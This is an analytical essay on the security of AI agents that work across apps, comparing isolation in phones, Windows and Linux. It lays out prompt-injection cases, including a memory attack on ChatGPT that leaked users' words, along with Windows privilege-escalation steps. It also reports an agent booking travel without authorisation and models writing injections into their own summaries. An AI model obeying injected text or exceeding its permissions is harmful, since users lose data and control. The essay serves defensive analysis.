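Willison then objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even without private data, and that an exception for it would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely only where nothing important to the user is at stake, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

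The reply fixes the rule by defining B very broadly. If every system that matters to the user counts as sensitive, then an agent that deletes the user's photos on a stranger's orders has all three properties, and the rule forbids it. But almost every app on a phone matters to its owner, so a phone agent without B could use very few apps. The rule also leaves out smaller harms. Meta mentions false information in the agent's answer, which on the parcel errand could be a wrong delivery time.

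### The cost of cutting a leg

Meta's Email-Bot needs all three properties to do its full job, as do many tasks that people want to delegate. Meta's usual answer is to have a person approve the risky step, though it concedes that this works poorly for background tasks and warns that users may approve without checking.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that user approval is a weak safeguard. In a study that Willison reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and in each session the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. By Anthropic's figures, its "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user at every step, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, also made 720 injection attempts in 72 scenarios against three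 Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. An Anthropic employee wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

If that claim holds, nobody needs to remove the data, the untrusted text or the way out, at least for coding agents. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before it runs the tests, using a program that steals data. The request looks like normal work, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The lesson of the 12 defences also applies to any attacks that Trajectory Labs fixed in advance. Willison has also passed on a warning that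 organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

OpenAI instead made the restriction on outgoing data optional. Its Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says that injected text can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and distort its answers. Willison liked the design because the limits are fixed rules and don't depend on a model's decisions, which an attacker could influence. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said that the mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk. Everyone else keeps the default, which Willison takes as a sign that the default offers no robust protection against a determined attacker.

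His advice has changed little since 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that new models were good at getting through firewalls, which made him keener to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### What survives a session

Meta counts properties within a session because it assumes that a fresh context removes whatever an attacker put in the old one. That assumption fails when an agent keeps memories between sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a three-step attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which kept "memories" about its user between conversations.

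1. The user had ChatGPT read a hostile document or website, and the text there made it store an instruction in its memories.
2. The user started new conversations, which loaded the memories.
3. In each of them, ChatGPT followed the stored instruction and displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's words, which sent them to the attacker's server.

The later conversations need not have included any web page or stranger's document. A developer who treated the memories as the user's own notes would have counted only private data and a way out, and approved the design. Willison (2025) quoted the objection that "Stateful systems can’t forget attacks". Siu and colleagues add that current tests usually reset the agent between tasks, so they cannot detect leaks from one session to another.

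The rule can still work despite this if developers treat the memory as untrustworthy input whenever a session that read untrusted text could write to it. They could also count writing to memory as a change of state and ask the user first. Meta's wording does not make clear whether writing to an agent's own memory counts. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that choices about memory do much to contain or amplify such weaknesses.

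When a long task fills the context window, many agents summarize the history and continue from the summary, which can carry instructions forward. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison notes OpenAI's report that some of its models in training had written prompt injections for themselves into such summaries, so the hostile text doesn't always come from outside.

A cross-app agent has this problem even if its maker gives it no memory, because the apps keep what it writes. Injected text in the notes app could make the agent save an instruction in the calendar during one errand. A week later, the agent could start with an empty context, open the calendar and read an entry that looks like the user's own, even if the user has since deleted the notes app.

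## Who the agent acts as: three views

A phone does not record whether the user or an agent typed a calendar entry, so an agent's entry looks like the user's own. People disagree about whether the phone should record this. Many app makers and security engineers regard a cross-app agent as a program that has bypassed the limits that apply to other programs. Companies that sell agents tend to describe them as an extension of the user. A third view is that an agent is a separate user of the machine and needs its own account and rights.

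### A breach of app isolation

Signal, a non-profit messaging service, encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices in a conversation can read them. But a device has to decrypt a message to display it, so an agent that reads the screen gets the plain text without touching the encryption. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has campaigned on this since at least March 2025. In a January 2026 interview (recording on Dailymotion), she described an agent that plans an evening out and brings the user's calendar, credit card and Signal chats into one context window. "Our encryption no longer matters", she told Bloomberg (2026), if an attacker only has to hijack that window. She calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

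In November 2026, Reuters found that Muse, an assistant Meta had launched in September, had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, though she had not knowingly connected Signal to Muse. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, Muse read Signal messages on Android through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac through the accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

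These tests support Whittaker's main point but show where she overstates it. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her as saying that an agent needs "something that looks like root permission", root being the Unix account that can do anything. Muse needed only permissions an ordinary user can grant. The iPhone result suggests that the leak depends on what each system lets a user hand over.

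Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, makes a similar argument about browsers. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops one website from interfering with another, so a news page can't read the bank account open in the next tab. An agent that works in every tab can carry information and commands between them. Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, accuses browser makers of deliberately dismantling decades of protection and calls the results "design choices, not vulnerabilities". According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, Zenity used a hostile page to make OpenAI's Atlas browser message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts without breaking WhatsApp's encryption. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, had already blamed inadequate isolation for the return of old web attacks.

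Calling an agent's access to other apps a breach assumes that those apps were isolated, but desktops isolated apps less than phones did. For example, ordinary screenshot programs on Windows could capture a Signal window until Signal blocked them in 2025.

### What Signal asks of operating-system makers

Signal blocked those programs because of Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. Microsoft had given developers no setting specifically for keeping their apps out of Recall. Signal therefore marked its window with the flag that film services use to prevent copying, which makes screenshots of the window come out blank (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*).

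Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president for strategy, compared this fix to a bandage on a bullet wound in a talk on 29 December 2025. An update to the operating system could undo it at any time. Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, a transcript of the talk, records three demands:

- Operating-system makers should stop deploying agents recklessly.
- Agents should stay out of every app by default. An agent could inspect an app only if the developer had agreed to it in a signed declaration.
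- Makers should document what their agents collect and show users a readable live log, with entries such as "agent captured screen".

The abstract of the Chaos Computer Club's *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025) also calls for letting users control AI access app by app and for protecting researchers who probe these systems.

Whittaker asked for less than the December proposal in a post of 20 November 2026, judging by the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*. Signal wants a documented way for an app to refuse AI access to its screens, files and notifications without breaking how the app works. The December proposal would have protected developers who did nothing, whereas an opt-out protects only those who know about it and use it. Tiwari and Whittaker had said that Signal might have overlooked Recall for a while if it had not been watching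 for such features.

In the meantime, Signal has begun blocking screenshots of its chats. It does so by default on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. It cannot do this reliably on a Mac, so it advises users to add Signal to Apple's list of apps that Siri may not use. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Klosowski (2026) welcomes the change as a useful barrier. Whittaker herself calls it "incomplete", according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Blocking screenshots does not stop an agent from reading files on the device.

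Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) describes Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing private data on trusted hardware in its own datacenters, which is meant to address worries about that data. Signal objects to this general approach because the AI provider would still decide how much privacy people get. Whittaker also doubts that confining the agent solves the problem. She said in the talk that an agent that can reach only email is safer but is no longer the general helper that companies advertise. She considers her own demands harm reduction too.

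### The user's own hands

On the delegation view, an agent that copies a Signal message into another app only does what its user could do by hand, using rights the user already has. The user should therefore decide whether to delegate that work, and no app or operating-system maker should be able to forbid it.

The companies' replies to criticism rest on this reasoning. Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts said that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions users had explicitly granted, and Google pointed out that Android users must deliberately turn on notification access. According to CTech, when Zenity reported its browser findings, some makers issued fixes and others replied that the behaviour was intended. These replies are short and come from companies that sell agents, and none explains why permission to read a screen should also cover acting on what a stranger has put there.

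The best support for delegation comes from accessibility, and much of it comes from Signal. Tiwari said in the talk that NVDA, a screen reader for Windows, relies on the same access as Recall, so Signal's block makes the app hard for disabled people to use. Signal acknowledged this in its 2025 post and made the block easy to switch off for that reason. If every developer could block all software that reads the screen, developers would decide which apps blind people can use. For somebody who cannot manage a touchscreen, an agent that taps on request may itself be an accessibility tool.

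Signal wants to block AI systems but not screen readers, which requires the operating system to tell them apart. On 16 November 2026, a test version of Apple's macOS split accessibility access from broader control of the device. The Korea Times reports that an Apple update that week closed the route Muse had used, although Apple says permissions people had already granted remain in effect. If the split works without harming assistive software, disabled users' needs will no longer be a reason to leave the same access open to every agent.

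Consent is a harder problem for this view. The Meta employee did not recall giving Muse any such permission. According to Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, Muse used permissions from its initial setup, and a permission granted for one purpose can open another app in ways the user doesn't expect. Whittaker compares agreeing to an agent to letting five men in to fix the plumbing on condition that they keep copies of the keys. Asking again at each step would make the consent more meaningful, but she argues that a system that keeps stopping to ask hardly counts as an agent.

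Hands also do what their owner intends. One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. Meta called the reported cases isolated incidents. Whittaker offers a calculation to show why errors should be common. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a task of 30 steps succeeds with probability

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

The 95% is illustrative, and the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. An agent that checks the screen after every action can notice a mistake and go back, so the true figure could be much higher. It could also be lower if mistakes are hard to undo, as the Airbnb booking was.

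People also make mistakes and fall for fraud, so an agent's errors would count against delegation only if agents did unwanted things, or obeyed strangers, much more often than the people they act for. Evidence that users don't understand the permissions they have granted would also weaken the argument for delegation, because it rests on their choice.

### A second user of the machine

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay of December 2025, argues that "LLM-based agents are computer users, not software applications" (an LLM is a large language model). An agent makes decisions with something like a person's freedom, yet it usually runs with all its owner's rights, which people rarely share even with others they trust. Companies, by contrast, give a new employee limited permissions and log what happens. The essay proposes the same for agents, which would turn a personal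 phone or laptop into a machine with several users.

The agent would have its own account, with a home directory and no administrator rights. Its owner would list the files and commands it may use. Its network traffic would pass through a proxy, a relay that permits only listed destinations. Limits on memory and processing time would stop a faulty agent from using up the machine's resources. Unix and Linux already have mechanisms for all of these controls.

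An account controls an agent's access to files but not what the agent sees in a window. The essay's second proposal is therefore that agents stop working through the screen. Each app would give them a separate interface of structured commands, and a privileged program, the broker, would pass commands between agents and apps, record them and enforce the owner's policy. A user who wants an agent to draft emails but never send them could withhold the "send" command. A program could also check the account number in a payment command, which it cannot do with a tap.

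The weakness of this view is that errands can require the user's own data. For the parcel errand, a separate account would start without the user's order history or conversations, so the user would have to share both. Once the agent has the conversation with the friend, a hostile line in it can still mislead the agent, whichever account the agent uses. The essay reports no test of the design against such attacks. It would count against this view if ordinary errands forced users to share nearly everything, because the agent's account would then have the same reach as their own. App makers may also decline to build the new interfaces, and agents would then go back to reading screens. According to the essay, app makers are likely to cooperate because a separate interface lets them tell agents from people and limit what agents may do.

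### Whom isolation protects

Suppose the friend in the parcel errand has sent the user a Signal message about an illness, set to disappear after a day. The user lets an agent search the conversation for an address, and the agent sends a screenshot to a company's server. The user agreed to this, but the friend did not, and Signal had promised that nobody outside the conversation would read their messages.

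The delegation view needs isolation to exist for the user's benefit, so that the user may waive it without anything going wrong. A good deal of ordinary practice supports this, because a friend who sends the user a message could never stop the user from showing it to somebody. Signal's help page *Screen Security* warns that the setting blocks screenshots only on one's own device.

Whittaker gives more weight to the other people involved. She says captured data "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation", according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. The friend knew the user might repeat something, but probably did not expect software to copy the conversation routinely. Signal has also warned that Recall might keep disappearing messages indefinitely. Even so, Signal lets each user switch its blocks off, so the friend is protected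 only by the default setting and a warning on the user's screen.

App makers also have a stake. In 404 Media's *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*, Whittaker describes a contract between Signal and its user, which Recall let the operating-system maker subvert. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that agents threaten "the ability to develop safely at the application layer". Android's share menu already accommodates this kind of interest by requiring consent from both developers. But a right to refuse agents would also serve companies with other motives. According to the essay on agent-use computers, user data and content are core assets of many platforms, which gives them strong reasons to keep agents out. Amazon, which is developing its own shopping agents, is suing Perplexity, whose agent shops for users, over alleged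 privacy vulnerabilities.

The second-user view starts from the need to protect the machine's owner from the agent, and its separate interfaces would also give app makers control. The friend would benefit only if Signal or the user chose to withhold the conversation from the agent. The practical disagreement is therefore largely about who can keep the agent out of an app. Apple's exclusion list for Siri lets the user do this, and Signal wants developers to be able to do it too.

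### The factual questions

Facts cannot decide how much the friend's wishes should count against the user's. They can decide much of the rest:

1. Had Windows stopped one program from controlling another's windows before agents arrived? If it had not, "breach" is the wrong word for what agents do there.
2. Had Linux desktops stopped it?
3. Which guarantees does a cross-app agent get past, and which still hold? Whittaker's claim is strongest if the sandbox protects little once an agent can see the screen.
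4. Does a click still show that a person meant it? Apps that rely on this cannot safely treat an agent as the user's hands.
5. How easily can a hostile app or web page steer an agent? Delegation loses its main justification if strangers can give the orders.
6. Can a system tie an action to the source that prompted it? If it can, an app could accept the user's requests and refuse a stranger's, even when the same agent delivers both.
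7. Does a separate account or virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) restore the boundary and still leave the agent able to do its job? The case for treating agents as second users depends on it.

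## Whether Windows had closed the problem: shatter attacks and privilege isolation

Before Windows Vista, which reached consumers in early 2007, any program on a Windows desktop could operate the windows of any other. Vista stopped ordinary programs from doing this to programs with administrator rights, but they could still do it to one another. Whether an agent on Windows breaches any isolation therefore depends largely on which programs it clicks in.

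### How one program could press another's buttons

When a user presses a key, moves the mouse or clicks a scroll bar, Windows generates a message and delivers it to the program, as Microsoft (2002) explained in a security bulletin. Programs also send messages, typically to coordinate their own windows.

Windows let a program send these messages to other programs' windows. According to *Shatter-proofing Windows*, by Close, Karp and Stiegler, it could attach access rights to a file but not to a window. It could protect a desktop, a container for windows and menus, but everything a user normally sees is on the same desktop. To send a window a click or some new text, a program needed only the window's handle, a number that identifies it, and any program on that desktop could look up the handle. Some useful software relied on this, such as utilities that move windows or type for the user.

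### Paget's shatter attack

The arrangement became dangerous when programs with different rights shared a desktop. By default, several Windows processes on the user's desktop ran as LocalSystem, an account with complete control of the machine. In August 2002, the security researcher Chris Paget published a four-step method, called a shatter attack because it "breaks" Windows, for taking over such a program.

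1. The attacker's program, running with an ordinary user's rights, found a privileged program's window that contained a text field.
2. It sent the field a message that removed the limit on how much text the field could hold.
3. It filled the field with "text" that was really machine code. The code was now in the privileged program's own memory.
4. It sent the privileged program a timer message, WM_TIMER, with the address of that code. The program ran the code with LocalSystem rights.

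The last step worked because of how Windows handled timers. A program can set a timer and name one of its own functions, a "callback", to run when the time is up. The timer message can contain the callback's address, and programs jumped to whatever address arrived, even if they had never set a timer. As at Tymshare, an outsider supplied a reference, in this case an address instead of a file name, and a program with greater rights acted on it.

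### Windows or the software makers

Paget announced the attack on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, and blamed the design of the Windows programming interface, which dated from 1993. Paget wrote that no patch could fix the problem, because the attack was one of a whole class of attacks. John Howie (2002) disagreed in *RE*, a reply posted to the same list about ninety minutes later. He said Microsoft bore some responsibility but mainly blamed companies that gave a LocalSystem program a window on the user's desktop. He knew of no Microsoft program that did so.

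In *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (September 2002), Microsoft largely agreed with Howie. It wrote that all services on the interactive desktop (the one the user sees) are peers by design and can make requests of each other, so each effectively has the privileges of the most powerful one there. Microsoft had published warnings about this since 1994, but it admitted that a small number of its own services ran there with inappropriately high privileges. It stressed that the attacker had to be able to log on to the machine. Close and colleagues called this disingenuous, since viruses and hostile web pages can run code without a password.

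In December Microsoft changed its position and said that a privileged program could safely share a desktop if it checked every request before acting on it. It now blamed the timer message, which undermined any such check. Its patch stopped programs from running a callback they had not registered. The patch also tightened security in several Microsoft services, although the company maintained that nobody could have compromised them without the timer flaw.

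Paget's 2003 slides, *Click Next to Continue*, listed other messages that could make a program jump to an address the sender chose, including one that sets how a text field breaks lines between words. *Shatter Redux* (Lavery, 2003), a paper for the security company iDEFENSE, described a related flaw that remained in many popular products. Paget had been right that the problem was wider than one message, but somebody could fix each of these flaws in the message or program concerned.

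Another attack in Paget's slides bears more directly on agents, because it needs no machine code. With three lines of code, a program could find the window of Norton Antivirus 2003, find the button labelled "Disable" and send the window the message that a click on that button would produce. Microsoft's advice to check every request does not help much here. A program can check whether an address is one of its own callbacks, but in this attack the request is valid and only its sender is wrong. Paget concluded that attackers could trivially break any security measure that relies on the graphical interface.

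Paget proposed a new version of the function that programs use to collect their messages. It would also report where each message came from, so that a program could refuse those from outside. Existing software would keep working, but developers would have to rewrite their programs to benefit, and Paget suspected that the Windows kernel did not track senders.

### Close's proposal

In 2005, Tyler Close, Alan Karp and Marc Stiegler of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories looked for a fix that would leave Windows usable. They first tried putting programs with different rights on different desktops, as Microsoft's statements implied. They opened three windows on a second desktop, then wrote a program that opened that desktop by name, moved itself there and minimised all three windows. The program needed no special privileges, so separate desktops were not much of a barrier. Running each program in its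 own virtual machine would have worked, but a copy of VMware cost almost $200 and each running machine needed at least 128 megabytes of memory.

They settled on job objects, an existing Windows feature for controlling a group of processes. A process cannot leave a job once assigned to it. One optional restriction stops processes in a job from using the handles of windows outside it. When they ran the shatter attack inside such a job, it still found the handle of its target, but the message meant to change the text field's length limit failed.

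The job restrictions had drawbacks. Users could drag items only between windows in the same job, and programs in a restricted job could not paste text, which Close and colleagues attributed to a Windows bug. They also found a worse bug that let a message addressed to all windows escape the job. Their test program used such a message to close every open window on the screen. Microsoft had promised in its documentation that this could not happen. The company accepted the report as a bug but did not consider it a security vulnerability.

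Close and colleagues meant each job to correspond to a privilege level, but the restriction does not depend on privilege. It could also keep a notes program from accessing the windows of a mail program with the same rights, which would have brought Windows closer to how phones separate apps. Microsoft instead chose a barrier based on privilege level.

### What Vista blocked

Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which runs most of an administrator's programs with limited rights and asks for consent before giving one of them full rights. Programs with different privileges now routinely shared a desktop. Microsoft had advised developers in 2002 to avoid this, and Windows now needed a barrier between the programs.

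The barrier rests on integrity levels. An integrity level is a label that Windows puts on each process, and a lower-labelled process is restricted in what it may do to a higher one. The main levels are low, medium, high and system. Ordinary programs run at medium, programs with administrator rights at high and system services at system level. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) applies the labels to windows. As Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista* sets out, a program cannot do the following to a program at a higher level:

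- send messages to its windows (Windows drops them but reports success);
- attach hooks, which intercept another program's messages;
- load its own code into the other program.

Sending synthetic input to a higher-level program fails too, because Microsoft lets a program drive any application's window this way only by special exemption. The barrier has small gaps. A higher-level program can choose to accept particular messages from below, and Microsoft sometimes lets a message through where blocking it would break a lot of software and the risk is low, according to *USER & GDI Compat, part 4*, its developer notes from before Vista's release. Vista also moved system services off the user's desktop, which put Paget's original targets out of reach.

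### What Vista left open

UIPI does not restrict interaction between programs at the same integrity level. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, applications at medium level face no restrictions on how they interact with one another. Almost all applications run at medium, even when the user is an administrator.

Microsoft had already given its reason in the 2002 bulletin, where it explained that an attacker would gain no additional privileges if the target had the same privileges as the attacking program. By that standard, a game that presses "send" in the user's mail program gains nothing, because the game already runs with the user's rights. But the user would hardly agree, and Android's designers did not, which is why they made each app a separate principal.

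The integrity mechanism also restricts reading much less than writing. In *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, Microsoft writes that the mechanism does not enforce confidentiality, so even a browser running at low integrity could read the user's files. UIPI does prevent an ordinary screen reader from reading the contents of an administrator program's window, but the clipboard and the desktop window, which owns the screen surface, remain shared between levels. An agent that works from screenshots can therefore probably see windows that it is not allowed to click.

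Programs could also reach each other without window messages. SiliconANGLE's *Critical new vulnerability discovered in all versions of Windows* (2019) describes a flaw that Tavis Ormandy of Google found in CTF, a module that handles text and keyboard input. CTF did not authenticate either end of a connection, and the flaw dated back to Windows XP.

### The exemption for assistive software

UIPI stopped screen readers and similar aids running with the user's ordinary rights from reading an administrator program's window or clicking its buttons. Microsoft's solution was UIAccess, a flag that exempts a process from many of the restrictions. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a process with this flag can, among other things, drive any application's window with synthetic input and read keystrokes meant for programs at every level.

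A program has to meet three conditions to get the flag:

- its manifest, a description built into the program file, requests UIAccess;
- it has a digital signature that traces back to a certificate the computer trusts;
- it is in a folder that only administrators can write to, such as Program Files.

The location rule is a policy setting that is on by default, while Windows always enforces the signature check. When the user starts such a program, Windows does not show its usual consent prompt, because some people may need the program to answer it.

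None of these conditions tests whether a program helps people with disabilities. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* tells developers that only assistive technologies should use UIAccess, but the certificate needs no special approval from Microsoft. An agent's maker could meet all three conditions with an ordinary signed installer. The maker could also argue in good faith that its agent is an assistive technology for people who cannot use a mouse, and Windows cannot check that claim.

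Sources disagree on how much the flag adds for a user who is not an administrator. According to Microsoft's guidance for assistive technologies, a program with the flag runs slightly above medium level for such a user and cannot access administrator programs' windows. James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, writes that the program can still send messages to those windows but cannot attach hooks to them. His account fits better with Microsoft's list of what the flag allows. He also writes that the program can reach high level by restarting itself 255 times, gaining a little each time.

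### Project Zero's findings

UAC never became a reliable barrier. In February 2007, Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft engineer, wrote that "neither UAC elevations nor Protected Mode IE define new Windows security boundaries", in a passage reproduced in *Very informative UAC blog post from Mark Russinovich*. Protected Mode IE was the version of the Internet Explorer browser that ran at low level. Microsoft therefore gave no priority to fixing the ways around UAC, and a public collection, UACMe, now lists 81 of them.

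Administrator Protection, a feature of Windows 11, is Microsoft's attempt to create a barrier that it will defend. Programs that need administrator rights run under a separate, hidden administrator account, so they no longer share files and settings with the user's ordinary programs. Microsoft asked Forshaw to examine the feature before its release. In two posts from January and February 2026, Project Zero reported nine ways to gain administrator rights without prompting the user. Five came from how Windows implemented UIAccess.

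The designers had separated the accounts, but a UIAccess program still ran as the ordinary user, and it ran at high integrity level if that user was in the administrators group. Programs at the same integrity level can attach hooks to each other, so a UIAccess program running at high integrity could take over any administrator program that opened a window.

1. The attacker changed a setting in the user's own profile so that the On-Screen Keyboard, a UIAccess program that comes with Windows, loaded the attacker's code.
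2. That code was now running at high level, and it set a hook to catch new windows.
3. It started Windows' disk cleanup task, which runs with administrator rights and shows no prompt.
4. When the cleanup program opened a window, the hook loaded the attacker's code into it.

Forshaw found other ways to take the first step. One used an installer package, which Windows 11 lets users install without administrator rights, to put a program in a folder that counted as secure. Microsoft fixed all nine bypasses. It removed that folder from the list of secure locations, and UIAccess programs now run with a restricted version of the hidden administrator's rights instead of as the ordinary user. Forshaw warns that anybody who gets code running at high level can still bypass the protection, and he thinks more rigorous testing would have caught many of the older flaws. As of 1 December 2025, Microsoft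 had switched the feature off because of a compatibility problem that Forshaw thought was unlikely to be related to his findings.

Five bypasses used the UIAccess exemption, which suggests that it is the barrier's weak point, even when Microsoft intends to defend the barrier. Administrator Protection also separates only the user from the administrator, not one ordinary program from another, so it would not stop an agent from carrying a login code between two such programs.

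### What an agent can do that Windows had blocked

The answer varies with the agent's level and with whether it has UIAccess.

| What the agent does | Before Vista | Since Vista, at medium level | With UIAccess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and types in another ordinary program | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Clicks and types in an administrator's program | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed, by Forshaw's account |
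| Takes in what is on the screen | Allowed | Mostly allowed | Allowed |
| Loads its own code into an administrator's program | Possible through shatter attacks | Blocked | Possible if the agent runs at high level |

For most errands, the first and third rows are the relevant ones. If the parcel errand runs on a PC with ordinary desktop apps, an agent that reads the order in one window and types in another does only what Windows already lets programs do. The hostile notes program could press "send" in the message program without an agent's help. So "breach of app isolation" poorly describes what an agent does among ordinary Windows programs. It fits better where one of the programs runs in an AppContainer, because the container keeps that program away from other apps' windows.

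The browser is a harder case. Microsoft ran Internet Explorer's web pages at low integrity level because it assumed that everything from the internet was untrustworthy. One stated aim was to keep an attacker's code in the browser from driving other programs on the desktop, and UIPI blocked its messages to them. If an agent at medium level reads a hostile instruction on a web page and then clicks in the mail program, the page has driven another program. UIPI has nothing to block, because no process has sent a message to a higher level. As Russinovich cautioned, Microsoft never promised that this barrier would hold. But it did obstruct web pages, and the agent gives them a way around it without any flaw in the browser.

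An agent does not fit well at any of Microsoft's integrity levels. The company considered medium level fine for everyday applications as long as users know where the input data comes from, and it expected programs that handle untrustworthy input to move to low level over time. By that test, an agent that reads web pages and strangers' emails belongs at low level, but there UIPI would stop it from clicking in almost every program the user wants it to operate.

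Some agent makers will instead want to give their agents UIAccess, because an agent at medium level gets stuck whenever a task leads to an administrator's window. UIAccess would also make a successful prompt injection more dangerous. Forshaw's example of what the flag makes possible is typing commands into an administrator's command prompt, which would run them. An ordinary agent that follows a hostile instruction on a web page can misuse the user's own programs and data. If the agent had UIAccess and such a window were open, the same instruction could lead it to change the whole machine, including other users' accounts.

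## Whether Linux desktops had closed the problem: X11 and Wayland

X11, the older Linux window system, dates from the 1980s and lets every program on the desktop watch and operate every other one. Its successor, Wayland, gives ordinary programs no access to other programs' windows, so a cross-app agent has to get that access by some special route. Under X11, the agent therefore has no separation between windows to undo, while under Wayland, whether it undoes any depends on the route it takes.

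### What any program can do under X11

Under X11, a single display server draws every program's windows and delivers keystrokes and clicks to them. The server typically admits any program that runs under the user's account and then treats them all nearly alike. In *Privileged File Access from Desktop Applications*, a message to a security mailing list, McVittie (2019) explained that each program can usually watch what the others display and what the user types into them, and can also send them forged input. An attacker who takes over one app can therefore reach the others.

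*RECREATIONWORLD* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs by studying running copies of them. To record a text editor's menus in one Ubuntu task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a short script that pressed the right arrow key, waited half a second and captured the whole screen, eight times. The script used two common tools, xdotool for the key presses and ImageMagick for the screenshots. It needed no permission from the user or the editor, and a hostile program in the same session could have done the same.

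### The security extension and its limits

The X Consortium, which then maintained the system, had looked into this by 1996. Wiggins (1996), in *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns*, assumed that a malicious client had already connected and tried to list the harm it could do. Wiggins's *Security Extension Specification* followed in November of that year. It divides clients into trusted and untrusted ones, and the server then treats an untrusted client as follows:

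- If the client asks for a trusted program's window, the server usually replies that no such window exists.
- While the user types into a trusted program, the client sees every key as unpressed, and it cannot seize the keyboard.
- If a trusted window covers part of the client's own window, a capture shows a filler pattern there.
- A request for something that a trusted program has copied to the clipboard returns nothing.
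- The server hides any extension that it does not consider safe, and refuses requests to it even if the client guesses its number.

These rules would have stopped the menu script from capturing a trusted editor, but few people used them. Peter Hofmann tested the extension on a current system, and Thom Holwerda reported the results on OSnews in August 2025. Untrusted programs could use only two other extensions, so they had no screen scaling or 3D graphics, and their keyboard layouts were broken. Users could not paste text copied from an untrusted program into any other program. Firefox ran without trouble, but many applications did not work at all. Hofmann's more basic objection was that two classes are too few, because an untrusted browser and an untrusted sandboxed program can spy on each other.

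The extension did have one everyday use, in the remote-login program SSH. In *is the X11 Security extension required for xauth?*, a message to a Gentoo Linux list, n952162 (2019) quoted an explanation of two SSH options. The option -X prevents a program that runs on another machine but displays its window locally from sniffing the local keyboard, and -Y removes that protection. n952162 asked why Gentoo left the extension off by default.

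X.Org later added a general framework for such checks, the X Access Control Extension (XACE), but according to the project's *Security* page, it inherited the old extension's gaps in coverage. Some people still think X11 was fixable. *X11 myth* (2021), a blog post, describes changing a few lines of the X server so that a keylogger recorded only what the user typed into its own window. The window manager could still read every key, and existing programs needed no changes. However, this fixes only one of X11's weaknesses, and someone would still have to decide which programs to exempt. *Securing X*, a set of slides by longtime X developer Keith Packard, suggests addressing another by disabling the testing extensions that synthesise input, but notes that this breaks accessibility.

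### Paget's marked events

Paget, who had shown that Windows programs could press buttons in one another's windows, argued in 2003 that X11 was better designed. Paget's reason was that an X11 message only notifies a program that something has happened, while a Windows message could be a command. X11 also sets a flag, send_event, on an event that one client sends to another, so the receiving program can ignore it.

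The flag offers limited protection because the server still delivers the event, and each program has to check for the flag and decide what to do. The flag shows that software sent the event but not which software, so a program that rejects flagged clicks rejects them from helpful tools as well as hostile ones. Input sent through XTEST, a testing extension, normally arrives without the flag because the server generates it as if it came from the user's own keyboard or mouse. The flag also doesn't stop a program from reading the screen.

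Agent makers run into the flag in practice. According to Cua's *Platform support*, the documentation for a driver that lets AI agents operate desktops, some toolkits (the libraries that supply a program's buttons and menus) reject synthetic events sent to a background window. The driver then reports a refusal to the agent. The documentation lists input to the front window as working.

### How Wayland separates programs

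Wayland merges the display server with the compositor, the program that combines all the windows into one picture. According to the Wayland project, the kernel passes each input event to the compositor, which sends it directly to a client. *xdg-app and a11y* (2015), a message from a developer working on browser sandboxing, says that Wayland clients can reach one another only through the clipboard and drag-and-drop. McVittie explained that normally only specially privileged connections may take screenshots, forge input or receive keys while another window has the focus.

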